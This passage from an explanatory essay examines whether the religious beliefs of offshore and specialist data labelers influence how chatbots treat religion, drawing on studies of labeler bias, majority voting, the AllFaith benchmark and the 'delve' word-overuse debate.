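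The other dataset, the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, does record religious affiliation, so Maurer and colleagues included religion among the characteristics they tested. No affiliation had an effect on its own that held up. The only effect involving religion that did hold up was that Hindu labelers rated comments with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters differently. The researchers attribute this to which comments Hindu labelers happened to receive.

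This is evidence against a large difference between members of different religions, at least in how they rate hate speech. But it doesn't directly contradict the American result from Mechanical Turk, which was about how important religion was to people, not which religion they belonged to.

When Maurer and colleagues reanalyzed the Mechanical Turk data, the importance of religion no longer had a consistent effect on its own. It mattered only in combination with whether the labeler thought a comment should be removed. That view and whether the labeler was fine with seeing the comment were the two characteristics that had an effect on their own in every portion of the data they analyzed.

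Those two opinions are nearly the same judgment as the toxicity rating, which makes the result hard to interpret. A devout worker who finds a comment more objectionable than a secular worker does will rate it more toxic and will also be more likely to want it removed. Comparing her only with secular workers who equally want it removed eliminates much of the difference we want to measure. The reanalysis also used only about 16% of the data, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed effects that would have remained in the whole dataset.

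The labelers in the data from 21 countries were split into two random halves, and each half was analyzed separately. The moral value of care was the only labeler characteristic that had an effect by itself in both halves. Purity, the value closest to religion, did not. Only about half of the effects found appeared in both halves, so even a second team with the same mix of countries, ages and values might label somewhat differently.

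### Kinds of comment and individual differences

Labelers' beliefs can have opposite effects on their ratings of different kinds of comments, and these effects can partly cancel out in an average over all comments. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People with more traditional values, such as obedience and respect for elders, rated vulgar posts as more toxic but anti-Black posts as less offensive. The analysis did not include religion, and holding traditional values is not the same as being religious. But a devout labeler could likewise be stricter than average about swearing and more lenient about a sermon that condemns homosexuality.

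Individual habits seem to affect labels more than group membership does. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the threshold at which an existing toxicity detector flags a comment. The detector became 86% more accurate on average when they adjusted the threshold for each person, but only 22% more accurate when they adjusted it for demographic groups. A developer would probably learn more about a labeler from her previous ratings than from her description of herself as devout.

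In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they predicted whether a language model would give a comment the same label as a human labeler. The measure of fit was only 0.015 when they used gender and ethnicity, and rose to 0.213 when they added other factors, such as the labeler's general strictness and the difficulty of the comment. They didn't test religion, and they predicted agreement with a model rather than the labels themselves, so this is only indirect support.

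The results are compatible if belief makes some people moderately stricter, especially about profanity, but most of the variation in labels comes from differences between individuals and between comments. Strict and lenient Baptists would then differ more from each other than the average Baptist does from the average atheist.

None of these experiments asked people to choose between a reply that recommends prayer and one that doesn't. Belief might matter more in that choice than in rating insults, because the choice is directly about religion. Researchers could use the PRISM data to check whether religious participants scored religious answers higher.

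### How a majority vote changes the result

Even when labelers disagree because of their beliefs, the final label may not show it. Suppose three people rate the toxicity of the hijab post from one to ten. A Muslim woman who sees a threat gives it an 8, and two others who see a political complaint give it a 2 and a 3. If scores above 5 count as toxic, the post is harmless by majority vote. It is also harmless by the middle score, 3, which some researchers use instead of a vote. If another person who sees a threat replaces the one who gave it a 3, the scores might be 8, 7 and 2. The post is then toxic by either method, and the rating of 2 doesn't affect the label.

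With three Hindu and three Muslim annotators, as in Bangladesh, a post's label could depend on which three of them receive it. Muslims are the majority in 10 of the 20 possible groups of three. If the Hindus and Muslims disagreed completely about a post, each side's label would have an even chance of being chosen.

In a large pool, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen labelers flag a comment is

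$$P=3q^2-2q^3$$

where $q$ is the share of the pool that would flag it. The table gives this chance for two cases. In the first, every devout labeler would flag the comment and nobody else would. The second uses the more modest difference from the earlier example, in which 44% of devout labelers and 30% of the others would flag it.

| Devout labelers in the pool | Chance of a toxic label if only the devout flag it, and all do | Chance if 44% of the devout and 30% of the others flag it |
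|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 23% |
| 30% | 22% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 70% | 78% | 35% |
| 90% | 97% | 39% |

In the first case, voting almost eliminates the smaller group's judgment, whichever group that is. In the second, changing the pool from 10% to 90% devout raises the chance of a "toxic" label by 16 percentage points. This is noticeable, but the devout labelers no longer decide the outcome alone, because many of them disagree with each other.

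Combining several ratings into a single label hides many disagreements between raters. Kumar and colleagues collected five toxicity ratings for each comment and used the middle one as the label. At least one rater saw some toxicity in 72% of the comments labelled "Not at all toxic".

Ahmed's team read more than 300 papers and found that the field generally treats the majority's answer as the truth. He objects in The Immanent Frame that this discards a lone dissenter's answer as noise. In a 2026 review, he and his co-authors also reject the idea that labelers are interchangeable, and cite research linking their labels to cultural identity and sensitivity to harm (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026).

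Ahmed's objection applies to religious minorities more than to believers in general. Nearly everyone in an office in Nairobi or Imus has a religion, so on a question that divides believers from unbelievers, a lone dissenter would usually be an unbeliever. Majority voting would then make the labels more religious than the workforce. On questions that divide one religion from another, voting would suppress the views of the smaller group, such as Hindus in Bangladesh or Muslims in most of India.

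## Whether labelers' beliefs reach the model

Most labelers in Kenya, the Philippines and India probably have a religion, and religious people may label some material differently than nonreligious people do. Yet chatbots seldom mention God. If the labelers' religion does affect their labels, either something else in the training outweighs that effect or the models are less secular than their critics think.

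### How secular the answers are

The main evidence that chatbots leave religion out comes from the AllFaith benchmark, which Wingate and colleagues published in May 2026. They belong to a consortium of four universities with religious roots: Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva. *AI models overlook religion, but also favor some faiths* reports that the benchmark was first presented that month at an AI ethics summit in Athens.

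The researchers collected 150 questions that don't mention religion but where a good answer might, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" They drew the questions from a search of about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations and from faith communities. Each of the 27 models answered every question once, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each answer mentioned religion at all. About one answer in twelve (8.4%) mentioned it.

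They also surveyed 1,125 Americans, who each rated ten questions on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. The scale ran from 1 ("Definitely not") to 5 ("Definitely yes"), and the average rating was about 3 ("Maybe").

The gap between people and models looks large partly because Wingate and colleagues kept only the questions with the biggest mismatch. If the models had mentioned religion in 30% of their answers to the 193 discarded questions, for example, the rate over all 343 would have been about 21%. Chance probably widened the gap too, because only about 33 people rated each question, and picking the largest mismatches favors questions that happened to get unusually high ratings.

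The survey is also hard to compare with the benchmark because it measured expectations rather than behavior. The survey's instructions described a conversation between two ordinary people, not a chatbot's reply, and the researchers didn't count how often people bring up religion when they answer such questions themselves. Someone who thinks religion might come up in advice about heartbreak could still leave it out of her own advice. Respondents even had high expectations of religion for "How old is the universe?", though a model that gives only the age hasn't obviously neglected anyone's faith.

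The scoring can both overcount and undercount religion. Meditation counts as a religious practice, so a tip about mindfulness could earn the point, but one answer that Wingate and colleagues print as an example of silence about religion suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". They also contradict themselves about grief, listing it in their results among the topics on which models mention religion more often and in their discussion among those on which models mention it least.

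One answer in twelve is still low for questions like these, but a model can leave religion out without being biased against it. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that a user had belonged to one group all their life and now felt drawn to another. They tried all 182 ordered pairs of 14 groups, which included atheists and agnostics, and had GPT-5.4 rate each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). On average, the models encouraged people to join the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths more than to leave them, while the reverse was true for atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses.

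If secular labelers had passed their outlook on to the models, we would expect the models to give more encouragement to people who want to become atheists. The results don't seem to come from religious labelers either. Catholic labelers in Manila could in principle explain the warmth toward Catholicism, but hardly any labelers are likely to be Bahá'í, so labelers' beliefs probably don't explain the warmth toward the Bahá'í faith.

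### What a model learns before the rankings

Wingate and colleagues attribute the models' silence about religion to alignment incentives, safety policies and advice-giving habits, not to the labelers' religion. They also wonder whether Grok 4.20 mentioned religion unusually often because its training text included posts from X.

Some of what a model learns from text survives the labelers' feedback. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models trained on top of different base models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. The reward models kept differences in values that the base models already had. So the same labels from the same people can produce reward models that favor different answers.

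In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) found something similar for racial bias. They applied three kinds of preference training to Llama 3 and measured which personality traits it associated with speakers of African American English. These associations hardly changed, even when they trained the model for three times as long or used other preference data. The model's associations with explicit mentions of race were easier to shift. Mentions of prayer are also explicit, so labelers might have more influence over them than over a model's hidden associations.

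Pretraining text can't fully explain why models don't give religious answers by default, because the internet contains a great deal of religion. The base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested gave answers closer to those of Protestants and Catholics than to those of atheists. Models can also give a religious answer when a user asks for one.

Example answers may set much of that default. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models first on example answers and then on preference rankings. Throughout training, they checked whether the models' replies took a supportive, opposing or neutral position on topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change.

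The training examples had a strong, early effect on the model's replies. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI model, raised its probability of a neutral reply on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, barely raised that probability and led to more supportive replies instead.

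The rankings usually changed a model's positions much less. Depending on the topic and method, the probability of a supportive reply rose by between 0.01 and 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, although 0.27 isn't negligible. They explain that the preferred and rejected replies in ordinary preference data often take nearly the same position. When they built pairs of replies that clearly disagreed, rankings could change a model's positions.

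If religion works like these political topics, labelers who write demonstrations have more influence than those who rank responses. But a developer who trains on WildChat or Alpaca uses an older model's replies instead of labelers' demonstrations, and the new model learns any reluctance to bring up God that those replies show.

### Religious replies that labelers never see

Labelers can't choose a religious answer if the model doesn't offer one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examined how common this problem is by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four replies and picked a favorite. For most prompts, the researchers wrote or edited three of the replies to express different values, such as traditional and religious ones, secular ones, and a balance of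 the two. They then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely.

In all five countries, people's choices varied widely but centered near the balanced replies. Many believers in India and Brazil may be content with a reply that doesn't push religion, even though national figures for belief might lead us to expect a strong preference for religious answers there.

The models' answers in English were nearly all on the secular side. When a model wrote four replies to a prompt in the usual way, at least one was traditional 15% of the time. Even if 90% of labelers always chose a traditional reply when there was one, they would choose one for only 13.5% of all prompts labeled.

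When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%. The same labelers would then choose a traditional reply on 54% of prompts. The researchers also tried to train models toward traditional values with four common methods. All four worked poorly with ordinary replies, including those in the PRISM data, and much better with the more varied ones.

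This is the best evidence for why devout labelers could have so little effect, but the traditional–secular scale covers more than religion. A reply that stresses obedience to parents could count as traditional without mentioning God. Models were less secular in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi, so an Indian labeler who ranks Hindi replies may have more religious ones to choose from than a colleague who ranks English ones.

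### Written rules and feedback from AI models

Developers' written rules are another possible cause, although Wingate and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents hardly mention religion. A rule can discourage religious advice without naming religion. For instance, a model that follows a rule against making assumptions about users might leave out prayer because the user hasn't said that she prays. The documents' wording is therefore weak evidence either way. A developer could test the effect by training two copies of a model that differ only in that one copy's rules explicitly allow it to suggest religious support.

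Rules for labelers can have the same effect. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labelers to picture a customer assistant, and the labelers Ahmed watched in Bangladesh had prompts that covered only explicit threats. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) argues that instructions to reward correctness and consistency lead labelers to favor standard English, even when they speak another variety themselves. A devout labeler could likewise learn to treat a secular tone as correct.

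Some developers have replaced many of their labelers with an AI model. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* reports that initial studies found AI feedback to work about as well as human feedback or better, at a much lower cost. In one version, constitutional AI, the designers write a list of principles and a language model judges which replies follow them. The designers' views enter through the principles, which the model interprets using what it learned from its training text.

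In some variants, people outside the company can still influence the principles. In collective constitutional AI, a representative group of the public writes them, so the members' religions could affect what they write. In inverse constitutional AI, a model infers the principles from labels that people have already given. If religious labelers had consistently preferred answers that mentioned prayer, that preference could become a written rule.

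### What a labeler is supposed to be doing

Coyne distinguishes three roles developers can give labelers, and a labeler's religion should matter much more in some than in others. For example, a Catholic labeler might have to choose between two replies to a widow, one of which suggests talking to a priest.

If the labeler's role is extension, she should choose the reply the designers would choose, so her faith matters only if it makes her misjudge what they would pick. They hired her only because they don't have time to judge every reply themselves, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree.

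If a labeler's role is to provide evidence, she tells the designers something they don't already know. They might want to learn a fact from her, such as whether widows who see a priest feel less alone. Or they might want to know what her community thinks, which an atheist who knows her Catholic neighbors well could also tell them.

If a labeler's role is authority, the designers let her decide because she represents the public. They should then accept her choice even if they would have chosen differently. Coyne compares a group of such labelers to a small legislature.

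| Role | What the labeler should go by | How much her own religion should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would choose | Very little |
| Evidence about a fact | What she knows | Little, unless the question is a moral one |
| Evidence about a community | What people around her think | Little, but her community's religion matters |
| Authority | Her own judgment as a representative | A great deal |

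Coyne classes InstructGPT as "extension" because OpenAI's researchers were open about aligning it to their own preferences. The religion of the Filipino and Bangladeshi labelers was therefore supposed to make little difference to their work.

Coyne cites an early Anthropic project as evidence. Anthropic mostly let its labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and it didn't remove people for disagreeing. As far as their locations are known, these labelers lived in the United States, where online workers are much less religious than the general public. So the secular-labeler claim is more plausible for Anthropic's early models than for InstructGPT, where many labelers came from religious countries and had less freedom to use their own judgment.

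Labelers rarely have the authority to decide a question themselves. One of Coyne's examples of such authority is "jury learning", in which a developer chooses which groups of labelers decide a question and in what proportions. A developer could use it to give Muslims a fixed share of the votes, but would first have to record labelers' religions, which few projects do. Offshore labelers would also have a weak claim to that authority under Coyne's conditions, because a team hired in Nairobi for its low wages doesn't represent a chatbot's users around the world.

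Few labelers know which role they have. Coyne points out that OpenAI told its labelers to make sure replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Some may have tried to guess what OpenAI wanted, while others may have followed their own convictions.

A simple calculation shows how often they would have to follow their convictions to change the outcome. Suppose the designers always prefer the reply without the priest and devout labelers always prefer the one with him. If a share $d$ of the labelers are devout, and labelers follow their own beliefs on a share $a$ of the items and copy the designers on the rest, the share of labels that favor the priest is

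$$s = a\,d$$

With 90% of labelers devout, $s$ passes one half only when $a$ is above 56%, which means labelers would have to ignore what the designers want on more than half of the items. In a team like the American workers on Mechanical Turk, of whom 47% named a religion, $s$ would stay below one half even if $a$ were 100%.

Coyne also warns that developers can avoid responsibility by presenting choices as the labelers' own when the company made most of them. Critics who blame secular labelers for a model's answers risk shifting responsibility away from the company in the same way.

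### The word "delve"

The best-known claim that offshore labelers have left a cultural mark on chatbots concerns "delve", a word ChatGPT became notorious for overusing. In *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, published in The Guardian, Hern (2024) wrote that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and proposed that African labelers had passed it on through their work. If he is right, labelers' habits can reach a model without anyone intending it, and their religious habits might too.

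Ugwuanyi checked the claim against a large international collection of texts. "Delve into" appeared about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022 and 4.7 times in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. It was most frequent in Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, rather than in those of Nigeria or Ghana. This undermines the idea that "delve" is distinctively African, but Nigerians could still use it more than Americans do. India also has many labelers, so the word's popularity there doesn't rule out labelers as the source.

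Tom Juzek and Zina Ward have tested whether human feedback leads models to overuse such words. In an earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), their tests with Llama were consistent with this explanation, but people seemed to react to "delve" differently from other overused words.

Juzek and Ward (2025) then ran a larger experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had two versions of Llama, one trained with human feedback and one without, continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts, and listed the words that the version trained with feedback used more often. "Nuanced", for example, was more than 80 times as frequent. They then recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa, from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, and showed them pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of these words they contained.

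The participants chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this preference as significant, but they used a test that assumes independent ratings, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that accounts for repeated ratings by the same person, but they tested its estimate of 52.4% against zero instead of 50%. The margin of error in that model is about three percentage points, so the participants may have had no preference.

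The experiment can't show where "delve" came from, because Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing the word, which people had begun to associate with AI. They also had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so they couldn't tell whether Africans like these words more than other people do. They suggest that the labelers' youth could explain the preference, or that people skimming unfamiliar text take impressive words as a sign of quality.

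*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) gives better evidence that labelers affect style. Chooi compared Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Scale AI had closed Remotasks in Nigeria between their releases. He measured how closely pairs of neighboring words in each model's output matched those in Nigerian and American texts. The two base models were about equally close to each variety. Further training moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English tends to do.

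Chooi assumes that Nigerians worked on Llama 2, which is likely but not documented. Meta also changed other parts of the training between the two models, and the Nigerian and American texts may differ in subject as well as style. His results for "delve" are inconclusive. The word was about four times as frequent in the Nigerian texts as in the American ones, but it appeared only five times in the Nigerian sample. Llama 3.1, which probably had no Nigerian labelers, used it 12 times, while Llama 2 used it 7 times in a slightly smaller sample.

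Even if labelers affect a model's style, they may not pass on their religious beliefs. A Nigerian labeler, for example, could make a model more formal without making it more Christian. Labelers reward or penalize style in every reply they rate, but few replies mention God. Guidelines may also discourage preaching, whereas they rarely forbid a word like "delve".

The ten word pairs that best linked Llama 2 to Nigerian English were ordinary, such as "it is" and "should be". Researchers could use Chooi's method to look for religious phrases, such as "by God's grace", in replies to personal questions. If those phrases had become more common in Llama 2 but not in Llama 3.1, that would be the first direct sign that labelers' religious habits had reached a model.

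### The move to specialist labelers

Since 2023, some labeling work has moved from low-paid generalists to people with degrees in particular subjects, many of them in richer countries. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the essayist circe, a research engineer at an AI company, describes a friend who labeled mathematics for Scale AI's platform Outlier while studying in Britain. He gave a model problems to solve, marked the first wrong step in its reasoning and corrected it. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, although half the tasks were reviews that paid $25. The essayist's father signed up through Scale AI after hearing of an $80 rate for people with doctorates.

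Generalists have meanwhile lost work. According to circe, xAI dismissed 500 of them in one night in September 2025, and the vendor Mercor dismissed thousands from jobs paying $21 an hour, then offered to rehire them at $16. iMerit also described a shift toward specialists in October 2025.

None of these sources counts labelers by country. The essay is one insider's account, and some of the dismissed generalists may have lived in the United States. Techsoma, an African technology site, criticizes platforms for excluding Nigerians from AI training work, but also says much of the world's labeling is still concentrated in poorer countries.

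A shift in where labelers live could change their religious makeup a great deal. Suppose a developer gets 80% of its rankings from countries where 1% of adults are religiously unaffiliated and 20% from the United States, where 28% are. If the labelers are typical of their countries, about 6% of the rankings come from unaffiliated people. If 80% of the rankings come from the United States instead, the figure is 23%. If labelers are more likely than their compatriots to be unaffiliated, by the odds ratio of 4.2 from Mechanical Turk, the same shift raises the figure from 16% to 50%. That ratio may not hold for specialists, whose religion is as poorly documented as that of the workers they replaced.

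The effect on a chatbot's moral advice would probably be smaller, because much specialist work has nothing to do with morality. A mathematician who corrects a proof has no more influence on how a model talks about grief than someone who outlines cyclists in images, but a doctor who rates advice for a dying patient's family might have some. Offshore labelers also remain important for their own languages, as Karya's work on Claude shows.

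The shift also came too late to have made chatbots secular in the first place. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was already closer to American atheists than to Protestants in 2022, when generalists still did much of the work. Earlier labelers may still have some influence on today's models, because developers now train on a lot of text written by other models. If a labeler in Dhaka wrote a secular reply to a widow in 2021 because the labeler thought the client wanted one, newer models may have learned from similar replies written by older models.
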